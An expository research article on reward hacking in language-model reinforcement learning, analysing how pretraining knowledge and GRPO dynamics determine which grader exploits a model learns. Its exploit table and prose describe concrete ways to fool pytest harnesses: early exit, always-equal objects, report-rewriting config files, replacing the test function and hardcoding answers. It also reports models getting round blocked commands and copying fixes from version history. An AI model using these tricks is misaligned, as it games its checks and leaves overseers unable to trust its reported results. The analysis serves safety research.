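# How pretraining knowledge shapes which exploits language models attempt

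## Graders, exploits and the stages of training

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing the intended task, and each such behaviour is called an exploit. Developers of language models encounter it mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts a task many times, a program called the grader scores each attempt, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a proxy reward because it tracks what the designers want only as far as the grader can check. Most graders allow more than one exploit, and a model usually settles on only some of them. One proposed explanation is that the choice depends on the text it was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

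One example is the coding task in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). The model gets a hard problem from a programming competition and must write a Python function that turns an input string into the right output string. The grader puts the model's files in a directory, adds a file with up to ten checks on the function's output, and runs pytest, a common program for testing Python code. The model earns four points if pytest reports success and the model has put its reasoning between the required markers. It can earn up to one more point for neat formatting.

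A model can earn the four points by solving the problem. It can also stop pytest before any check has failed, return an object that compares as equal to whatever the check expects, or supply a file that changes pytest's report. The reward is the same for each method, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one. Yet when Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with the same recipe and preparatory documents, two came to favour the early stop and a third favoured changing the report, while the fourth took up the early stop later and less often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to use the available loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

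### What a model learns before it meets the grader

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training shapes those probabilities in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate models for every stage. Some experiments discussed later also use it.

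*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training that begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training continues this on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. These include some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens, trains the model to handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little practice as an assistant.

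Post-training starts from the base model. In supervised finetuning, the model imitates example responses, and in preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning comes last, and its tasks include problems whose answers a program can check. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

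The starting model is the model at the beginning of reinforcement learning, and developers differ on how much training comes before it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI skipped supervised finetuning for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model. Ettinger and colleagues released a similar variant of Olmo 3 so that others could study how the base model's data affect reinforcement learning. In every case, whatever the starting model can recall about test software comes from text it has already seen. Manuals, forum answers and public code explain how programs end and how test frameworks report results, which is what someone needs to know to get round a grader.

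### How GRPO chooses among sampled behaviours

DeepSeek-AI scored competition code by running it against predefined test cases. It preferred fixed rules like these to a learned reward model because it had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Fixed rules also have loopholes, but these are in the software that applies them.

Many current experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close relative of it. For each prompt the current policy produces a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete response or attempt. The grader gives rollout *i* a reward, and the algorithm computes the rollout's advantage by comparing that reward with the others in the group of size *G*:

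$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16 rollouts, Hu and colleagues used 16 or 32, and Shao and colleagues used 64.

Suppose 16 rollouts attempt a problem that is too hard for the model. A pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and only one rollout passes, because it stopped pytest early. The mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploit an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the 15 failures about −0.26. Had eight of the 16 passed, each pass would have received only +1. A lone success on a hard problem therefore gets a large advantage, whether it came from a clever solution or a trick. This is one reason experimenters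 who want to observe exploits pick hard problems. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) discarded problems that a strong commercial model could solve in a single try.

When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group provides no training signal. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops prompts on which no rollout succeeds. GRPO reweights the outputs that the model samples. It does not inspect the grader for weaknesses or search through possible programs, so an exploit that would earn full marks has no effect on training unless some rollout contains it.

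"Never" has to cover the whole run, though, not just its first steps. The rollouts come from the current policy, which changes during training, so a behaviour that is very rare at first may become less rare once an update has favoured something similar. Runs can also be long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or more than five million rollouts in total.

### Five exploits and what it takes to think of them

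A test harness is the software that runs submitted code against tests and reports pass or fail. Hu and colleagues explain that the harness in the opening example can be exploited because pytest both executes the model's code and loads the model's files, which gives the code access to the harness testing it. Five exploits recur in the experiments, and the last two do not depend on pytest.

| Exploit | What the submission does | What a programmer must know |
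|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Ends the program with the code for success before any failure is on record | Programs return a status code when they end, the harness trusts that code, and the tests share a process with the submission |
| Always-equal object | Returns an object that claims to equal anything | Python lets a class define its own equality, and the checks rely on that definition |
| Report rewriting | Adds a configuration file that turns failures into passes in the test report | pytest automatically loads a file of a certain name, and that file can alter results |
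| Replaced test function | Defines the very function that is supposed to run the tests | The function's name, and the fact that the grader will run whatever definition it finds |
| Hardcoding | Returns stored answers for the tested inputs | The expected outputs |

Hu et al. and Golechha et al. both study the first three, which they took from earlier experiments at Anthropic by MacDiarmid et al.

Exploits differ greatly in how much prior knowledge they require. Hardcoding requires almost none if the answers are in view. In one of the two environments in *SimHack* (2026), the prompt asks for the most minimal code that passes the examples shown, and the loophole check runs only those examples, so a program that hardcodes their answers gets full reward. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) lets the model open the file of test cases but holds back up to ten others, which a program built around the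 visible ones may fail.

Replacing the test function takes a little more knowledge. In the other *SimHack* environment, the prompt names the function that will evaluate the model's solution but doesn't show its code. The model can write its own function with that name, and the loophole check then runs the model's version. The name is the only fact a programmer could not have guessed, and the prompt supplies it. Wong, Engels and Nanda built a comparable coding environment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, can overwrite the evaluation tests.

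By contrast, it is hard to see how anyone would arrive at report rewriting without having read about pytest's configuration files. The prompt can supply some of this knowledge, though. Hu and colleagues told their trained coders in the prompt that pytest loads any additional files before the tests run, but the model still has to come up with the right file name and contents. A fair test of prior knowledge must therefore track what the prompt reveals.

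Measured exploit rates also depend on how researchers count exploits. Hu and colleagues grade every submission a second time with a strict evaluator that doesn't affect the reward. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly and compares the text of its answer with the expected text. An early exit then produces no answer, an always-equal object fails because the evaluator compares strings, and the configuration file is never loaded because the evaluator doesn't use pytest. A submission counts as a confirmed exploit if a detector finds one of these three mechanisms in it, the leaky harness passes it and the strict evaluator fails it. This count misses hardcoding, because a stored answer matches the expected text. In the runs that followed document training, hardcoding was the main reason the two Qwen models passed the strict evaluator at all. A model can therefore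 have a low rate of confirmed exploits and still hardcode many answers.

### Adding knowledge on purpose

Rerunning a large model's pretraining with and without particular documents, such as pages on pytest, is impractical, so researchers add knowledge to a finished base model instead. They use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further pretraining-style training on generated articles, papers and posts that state chosen facts. Golechha and colleagues train an Olmo 3 base model on roughly 70,000 such documents describing the first three exploits, give it a short course of instruction tuning, and then start reinforcement learning with prompts that do not mention the exploits. A simpler alternative is to describe the exploits in the prompt, but the model then has the descriptions in its context during every attempt, so the experiment no longer tests whether it recalls the exploits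 unaided.

Hu and colleagues generated such documents from seven key facts that they wrote themselves. For each fact, a language model proposed 50 kinds of document that might mention it, then ten ideas for each kind. It then wrote the documents, repeating this last step 20 times with fresh samples. After filtering, 49,152 documents remained. The researchers trained the base model on these as raw text, without user or assistant turns. They then instruction-tuned it on 50,000 ordinary conversations, from which they had removed any that contained terms such as "reward hack", so that this stage would not teach the exploits by accident.

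SDF is an imperfect stand-in for natural exposure. Golechha and colleagues' documents total about 150 million tokens over two passes, or about 0.0025% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, but the model is trained on them all at once, near the end of training, and by default with nothing else mixed in. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead mixes about 56,000 documents in equal parts with standard pretraining text, and starts from a model that has already had instruction tuning. The documents may convey an attitude towards an exploit as well as the technique. Hu and colleagues state in one sentence of their key facts that a configuration file can patch pytest's report and that doing so is misaligned, whereas *Shallow Beliefs* presents reward hacking as compatible with aligned behaviour. An effect of SDF could therefore come from the mechanism described, the attitude expressed, or the model's recent training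 on the topic.

### The claim in two strengths

Models also attempt exploits where no one has planted documents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects cases from frontier developers. When the developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next blocked certain GitHub actions, the model's agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The survey also cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. METR tested a finished model, so this figure cannot show which exploits training reinforced.

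*Maco-RL* (2026) reports first-hand that, during training on software-repair tasks, models retrieved the official fix from the project's version history or copied the missing function from another copy of the code in the environment. Such environments start from an old state of a public repository, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that careless preparation can leave the later history inside. Finding the fix in that history requires knowing that a repository keeps its past versions and that a command will display them, which is everyday knowledge for programmers, but it requires no knowledge of test harnesses.

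The weak form of the claim is that prior knowledge changes which exploits a model tries. To establish this, it would be enough to train two models against the same grader, where only one has already learned about a particular exploit, and find that their attempts differ. The strong form is that prior knowledge determines which exploits the model ends up learning. This is much harder to defend, because the number of rollouts, the difficulty of the problems and the wording of the prompt also affect whether a first attempt becomes a habit. If changing one of these changes which exploit the same starting model ends up learning, the strong form is false.

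## What the theory of optimal policies says about exploits

Hu and colleagues' four models had the same grader but did not all settle on the same exploit. The mathematical theory of reward hacking cannot explain the difference, because it is based only on the rewards and leaves out how a model comes to try something. Its central definition comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares the proxy reward with a true reward, an idealised score for what the designers want. A policy's expected return under either reward is the average total score it would earn over many attempts.

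Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the two expected returns of a policy π. The rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

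Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever one choice of rooms scores higher than another on it, that choice is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2.

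### The theorem for all stochastic policies

The robot picks a fixed set of rooms, whereas a language model samples its responses, so its policy is stochastic. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are always hackable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same expected return under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but both exceptions are necessary. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but it holds regardless of how the environment responds to them.

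This is a demanding standard, and a proxy can fail it without containing a loophole. Suppose a model can write a broken program, a partly working one or a correct one, and the designers value these at 0, 0.5 and 1. A pass/fail grader scores them 0, 0 and 1, so it never scores a worse program above a better one. A model that always writes the partly working program has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0. If it switches to writing a correct program a quarter of the time and a broken one otherwise, its proxy return rises to 0.25 and its true return falls to 0.25. The rewards are therefore hackable, even though the model has not cheated.

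The proof rests on the fact that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts. The visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. Expected return multiplies each count by the reward for that state and action and adds up the results:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its visit counts slightly in any direction possible for visit counts. The visit counts that give the same true return as this policy form a flat surface, and so do those that give the same proxy return. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at the policy's own visit counts, and in one wedge between them the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. A small step into that wedge gives a second policy, and the two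 policies are the pair that the definition requires.

If the surfaces coincide, the two returns may increase in opposite directions, in which case any step off the surface gives such a pair. Otherwise they increase in the same direction, and because both are linear, they rank all policies in the set the same way, not only nearby ones, so the rewards are equivalent. The argument does not apply to a trivial reward because its return does not increase in any direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two returns, and extends it to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

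Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also holds, with the same exceptions, for the policies within any fixed margin of the best return, however small that margin is. The disagreements can therefore occur even among policies good enough for a competent training run to produce, though they may be small when the margin is small.

### Three exploits with the same score

The theorem establishes that proxy and true reward will disagree somewhere, but this implies little about which exploit a model learns. Suppose a model faces a single coding problem that is too hard for it. The whole response counts as one action, so the visit counts are the probabilities of the possible responses. Suppose there are four possible responses. An honest attempt fails, while exploits A, B and C each pass. The exploits could be the early exit, the always-equal object and the rewritten report from the pytest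 environment. The proxy reward is 0 for the honest attempt and 1 for each exploit. The true reward is 0 for the honest attempt and −1 for each exploit, assuming that a false pass is worse than a visible failure.

If the model gives the exploits probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, its expected returns are

$$J_{\text{proxy}} = a+b+c \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}} = -(a+b+c)$$

Moving any probability from the honest attempt to an exploit raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the rewards are hackable. This depends on the −1. If the designers regarded an exploit and an honest failure as equally worthless, the true reward would be the same for all four behaviours, and therefore trivial. By the definition, the rewards would then be unhackable on this problem, even for a model that only exploited the harness.

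The highest possible proxy return is 1, and the model reaches it whenever *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. Always using A, always using C, and mixing all three in any proportions are therefore all optimal policies. Swapping the labels A and C leaves both formulas unchanged, so we can't show from these rewards alone that a model will learn A rather than C. The formulas also don't include the number of attempts it takes to come up with an exploit. Both A and C have a proxy reward of 1, even if A is a line that every programmer knows and C needs a file with exactly the right name and contents.

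An exploit is reachable for a training run if the run is likely to sample and reinforce it within its finite number of rollouts. The theory contains nothing that could make any one of A, B and C less reachable than another. It is consistent with Hu and colleagues' results, but it would be equally consistent with the opposite results.

Optimality is no better a guide to which exploit a model will use when graders score exploits differently, as real graders may. Suppose exploit C earns 1.01 because it leaves room for a small formatting bonus. Always using C is then the only optimal policy, no matter how obscure C is or how small the bonus. Read as a prediction, the theory would imply that every sufficiently trained model ends up using C, even if it had never encountered the configuration file C depends on.

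### From "an exploit exists" to "training will find it"

People often move from the existence of an exploit to the expectation that training will discover it. Written out in full, the inference has these steps:

1. The proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial, and they rank some policies differently. This depends on the grader, and it is hard to doubt for any grader that runs a handful of tests.
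2. Some change of policy therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The theorem supplies this step.
3. At least one such change leads to an exploit. The theorem does not guarantee this, as the pass/fail example shows, but inspecting the harness can establish it.
4. At some point in training, a rollout uses the exploit.
5. The updates then make the exploit more likely until it is common.

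The theorem does not show that training will find the exploit, because it has no bearing on whether any rollout will ever use it. The set of all stochastic policies includes policies that favour responses the starting model is very unlikely to write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of only 20 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about five million rollouts. A run of that size can try only responses that its policy gives an appreciable probability at some stage, and the theory of optimal policies does not explain where those probabilities come from.

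Assuming that training ends at an optimal policy does not close the gap. Under that assumption, the model must learn some exploit on the hard problem above, since only exploits pass. But a model cannot settle on a behaviour that none of its rollouts has shown, so the assumption presupposes the missing step, that some rollout showed an exploit. The assumption also leaves open which exploit the model learns, since every mixture of A, B and C is optimal.

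Skalse and colleagues do not assume that training finds an optimal policy. They note that reinforcement learning often finds suboptimal policies, and that better optimisation can suddenly produce behaviour no one had seen before. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulation of a running animal, in which later work produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The simulator's rules had always allowed this gait, but earlier agents had not found it.

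Skalse and colleagues' theorem concerns when optimising a proxy *could* make behaviour worse, and was not meant to forecast when it will. They chose a strict definition because optimisation is too unpredictable for anyone to rely on an agent missing a bad policy. They state that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future work weight each disagreement between the proxy and the true reward by the probability of encountering it in training. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would have low proxy reward and high true reward, so it counts towards hackability, but the agent is very unlikely to do it along the way.

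Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine imperfect proxy rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five. All nine were probably hackable in the formal sense, since a hand-made proxy is unlikely to rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. If so, the researchers could not have predicted from hackability alone which five would lead to reward hacking.

The reply succeeds, so the theorem does not conflict with the claim that prior knowledge affects which exploits a model tries. The theorem shows that designers cannot infer from the rewards alone that every improvement in score is safe, unless their proxy is trivial or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes further by proposing a hypothesis on which reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of optimisation under information bottlenecks. That hypothesis is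 about what training does, so it needs evidence about training, which Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not provide.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem covers sets of policies in which a policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Finite sets don't allow this, and Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for them. For any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a proxy that is unhackable with respect to the true reward but neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

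One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses. At the first tie, the reward no longer distinguishes the tied policies, but it has not yet put any pair in the wrong order. That reward is the proxy, provided the path avoids rewards under which all the policies tie at once.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that some sets of policies have no interesting unhackable proxy, meaning one that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Suppose the set contains only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. The same failure occurs whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single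 line. The corrected result therefore requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line, a condition that most sets of three or more policies meet.

Whether the pass/fail grader is hackable depends on the set of policies. Suppose the set has just three policies: one always writes a broken program, one a partly working program and one a correct program. The grader is unhackable relative to this set because it scores two levels of quality the same but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Adding a policy that writes a correct program a quarter of the time and a broken one otherwise makes the grader hackable, even though the set is still finite. The finite-set result therefore means that some unhackable proxy exists, but the proxy the designers have already built may be hackable. There may also be few unhackable proxies to choose from. In one small environment with four deterministic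 policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward that made three of them tie made the fourth tie as well.

The finite set could be the policies that training actually reaches, since a run passes through finitely many of them, one after each update. Under this restricted definition, whether the rewards are hackable would also depend on which exploits the model uses during training, which the theorem for all policies misses. Suppose a model never writes any of the three exploits during training, and its honest successes earn the same under both rewards. Then the proxy and the true reward rank every policy in the run identically, although the harness is as exploitable as before. If the model had known about early exits and come to use them on hard problems, the run would have included a pair of policies that made the rewards hackable.

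The reading is coherent, but it does not make the theorem useful for prediction. The theorem takes the set of policies as given, whereas the policies that a run reaches depend on the starting model, the proxy and random sampling. If a designer replaced the grader with the unhackable proxy that the theorem guarantees, the rewards would change, and so would the updates. The new run would then pass through different policies, to which the guarantee no longer applies. Nobody can list the policies until the run is over, so predicting whether an exploit will appear among them requires knowing what the model is likely to try.

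### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the definition of reward hacking depend on which behaviour is likely. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal over a familiar range of behaviour. In traffic control, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys given how people normally drive. But an optimised controller can raise the average by making cars wait indefinitely on the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do, so that the motorway stays clear.

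Their definition therefore begins with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a language model, the natural reference policy is the starting model.

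Extending the coding example to many problems shows how this works. On the hard problem alone, the proxy and the true reward are exact opposites, so the grader does not qualify as a proxy. Suppose instead that half of the problems are easy and the reference policy solves them honestly, earning 1 under both rewards. On the hard half it almost always fails honestly, and exploits make up 1% of its attempts overall. The correlation between the rewards is then about 0.92, and the reference policy's true return is 0.49. A policy that maximises the proxy must use an exploit on every hard problem. Even if it still solves the easy ones honestly, its true return is 0, which is below the reference policy's 0.49, so it is reward hacking.

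The reference policy's true return is also the threshold for reward hacking, so a weak reference policy sets that threshold low. Suppose the reference policy solves only half of the easy problems, and the designers value an exploit at 0, like an honest failure. Training could then teach the model to solve every easy problem and use exploits on every hard one. Its true return would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so by this definition no reward hacking would have occurred. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) study tasks for which no high-performing reference policy is available. They call a proxy misspecified when the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the best policy could, so their definition does not depend on the reference policy's quality.

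The reference policy brings what a model already does back into the definition, but the definition makes limited use of it. Laidlaw and colleagues still use an optimal policy to decide whether a proxy is hackable, and A, B and C still tie on that test. The correlation doesn't separate them either, since it stays at 0.92 whether the 1% consists entirely of A or is split evenly among the three. As the share of exploits falls towards zero, the correlation rises towards 1, so a grader looks most trustworthy when the reference policy never uses the grader's loopholes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes the same point more generally, showing that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be for behaviour the reference policy never produces.

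A second result in *Correlated Proxies* does distinguish between exploits. It is a lower bound on how much a trained policy improves on the reference policy's true return, and it weakens as the trained policy's behaviour moves away from the reference policy's. Switching entirely to an exploit that the reference policy rarely uses moves the model further than switching to one it uses often, so A, B and C can differ in how far they move the model even when they earn the same reward. The bound is the theoretical case for penalising a model when it moves away from its starting point. It does not apply to behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

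Training can still find exploits that are far from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues optimised proxies without any penalty in five environments, and in all five the true reward fell below the reference policy's. In the one that involved a language model, it dropped from 16.37 to 9.16. The trained policies usually reached these lower rewards through states and actions that were very unlikely under the reference policy. Training can therefore make an initially rare behaviour common, but neither the definition nor the bound indicates how rare a behaviour can be before a run of a given length fails to find it.

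## How the starting model's probabilities decide which exploit is learned

How rare an exploit can be before a run misses it is partly a matter of counting. Suppose exploits A, B and C, which earn the same reward, have different starting rates, meaning that they make up different shares of the starting model's rollouts. A appears in 1 rollout in 100, B in 1 in 10,000 and C in 1 in 10 million. Each training step samples 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, or 1,024 in total. If the rates stay where they started, the probability that an exploit with rate *p* appears at least once in *N* rollouts is

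$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Exploit | Starting rate | Average uses per step | Average wait for the first use | Chance of any use in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 10 | Under one step | Almost 100% |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10 steps | Almost 100% |
| C | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | About 9,800 steps | 10% |

The longer the run, the more likely C is to appear. The chance is about 4% in 400 steps and reaches 50% only after about 6,800 steps. Over the roughly five million rollouts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the chance would have been 41%.

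The formula also applies when researchers sample the starting model to look for an exploit. If 10,000 rollouts contain no exploit, they can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 3,300. A test of that size would miss B 37% of the time, yet training would sample B about once every ten steps. A measured starting rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model will not find an exploit during training.

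### What one appearance is worth

When exploit C produces the only success in a group of 16 rollouts, that rollout gets a GRPO advantage of about 3.9, the same as it would with any other exploit. The advantage shrinks as more rollouts in the group succeed, so the counts in the table should include only rollouts on problems that the model often fails.

A model has to be rewarded for an exploit more than once before the exploit becomes a habit. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives GRPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to raise a response's probability once it exceeds 1 + ε times its value when sampled. If ε is 0.2 and each appearance raises an exploit's rate by exactly 20%, C goes from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 8.3 million after its first appearance. Later appearances come sooner as the rate grows, but the total wait until the exploit reaches 1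 in 100 is still about six times the wait for the first, or about 58 steps for B and more than 58,000 for C. Shao and colleagues' original GRPO clips each token separately, so a long response's probability can rise by more than 20% after one appearance.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The usual one is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's responses. Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives response *y*, and π(*y*) is the trained model's. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise

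$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Since λ is the same for every response, solving for π(*y*) gives

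$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For two exploits, the ratio of these expressions is their starting odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / β). When A, B and C earn the same reward, that factor is 1, so at every β the odds stay at 100 to 1 for A over B and 100,000 to 1 for A over C. With the penalty, the starting model alone therefore determines the odds between equally rewarded exploits, which the unpenalised optimum leaves undetermined.

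The value of β does affect whether the model uses an exploit instead of failing honestly. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. If only one exploit is available, the odds of using it rather than failing are about 220 to 1 for A, 2.2 to 1 for B and 0.002 to 1 for C. If all three are available, the optimal policy uses A 98.6% of the time, B 1% and C 0.001%. Halving β to 0.05 would raise C's odds against failing to about 49 to 1, but A would still be 100,000 times as common as C.

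The same formula applies to the 0.01 formatting bonus that made C the only optimal choice in the previous section. With β = 0.1, A is still about 90,000 times as likely as C, down from 100,000 times without the bonus. C becomes more likely than A only if β is below about 0.0009.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different penalty, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. When a whole response counts as one action, this is the sum of π(*y*)²/π₀(*y*), minus 1. By the same derivation, equally rewarded exploits again keep their starting odds, but each exploit's gain grows in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially. Under the KL penalty, A is as common as honest failure when β is about 0.22, and C, if it is the only exploit, when β is about 0.062. Under the χ² penalty, these values are about 0.01 and 0.0000001. Making a KL penalty about 3.5 times weaker can therefore make a very rare exploit as common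 as honest failure, whereas a χ² penalty would have to become about 100,000 times weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise found that results tended to depend less on the exact coefficient with χ².

The penalty can preserve the starting odds only if it compares the probabilities of individual behaviours. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also analyses a penalty on only the total share of bad behaviours, and finds that it does not itself change how that share is divided among them. Even the full KL penalty guarantees the starting odds only at the optimum, which a training run may not reach. Lochab and colleagues summarise *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) as showing that KL-penalised training amplifies the starting model's imbalance among correct answers.

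### Training without the penalty

Some runs use no such penalty; Lochab and colleagues set β to zero throughout. The optimum then leaves the choice among A, B and C open, and the path of training decides it. The simplest model of that path gives each behaviour *i* an adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad J=\sum_i p_i r_i$$

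Here *J* is the average reward. Raising one logit raises that behaviour's probability and lowers all the others in proportion, so the derivative of *J* is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

Plain gradient ascent moves each logit at a rate equal to this derivative. The log-odds between A and B are $z_A - z_B$, so if both earn *r*, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=(p_A-p_B)(r-J)$$

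This is positive as long as A is more common than B and the average reward is below *r*. A's lead over B therefore grows, even though both exploits earn the same reward. This happens because the model learns from its own samples, which include A more often than B, so the derivative contains the factor $p_i$.

B barely benefits from training at all. Write $w_i$ for $e^{z_i}$, and choose the logits so that each $w_i$ begins equal to the starting rate. With a reward of 1 for every exploit, the equations above imply

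$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{w_i}\right)=-\frac{1-J}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The right-hand side is the same for all three exploits, so their values of 1/*w* fall by equal amounts from starting points of 100 for A, 10,000 for B and 10 million for C. A's value can fall by at most 100, since its weight becomes infinite as 1/*w* reaches zero. At that point B's value has fallen only to 9,900, so its weight has grown by 1%. If honest failure is the only other behaviour, the odds of A over B rise from 100 to 1 to about 980 to 1 when A makes up half of the attempts, and to about 9,800 to 1 when it makes up 99%.

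GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this. It makes updates larger when successes are rare, but every success in a group gets the same advantage. Lochab and colleagues prove that the expected change in log-odds between two correct answers is again proportional to the difference in their probabilities. They checked this with a softmax policy over a finite list of outputs, three of them correct, so they could track every probability exactly. Training concentrated probability on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in the first samples determined which correct output came to dominate.

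B could also beat A by chance in a particular run, since the equations describe only the average update. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that with a small enough step size and no KL penalty, GRPO in a similar model converges to a single behaviour with probability 1, but it does not establish which one. B is unlikely to win if A starts out 100 times as likely as B, but if two exploits have similar starting rates, the outcome may vary from run to run.

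*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with imitation. In a test with two rewarded actions, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, favoured the one that was already more probable. Maximum-likelihood training, which imitates given examples, tended to raise the less probable one by a larger factor. Imitation has no factor of $p_i$ to slow the learning of a rare behaviour, because the examples come from outside the model. Training on documents might therefore teach exploits that reinforcement learning would hardly ever sample, though reading about an exploit is not the same as imitating a program that uses it.

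### How much depends on the update rule

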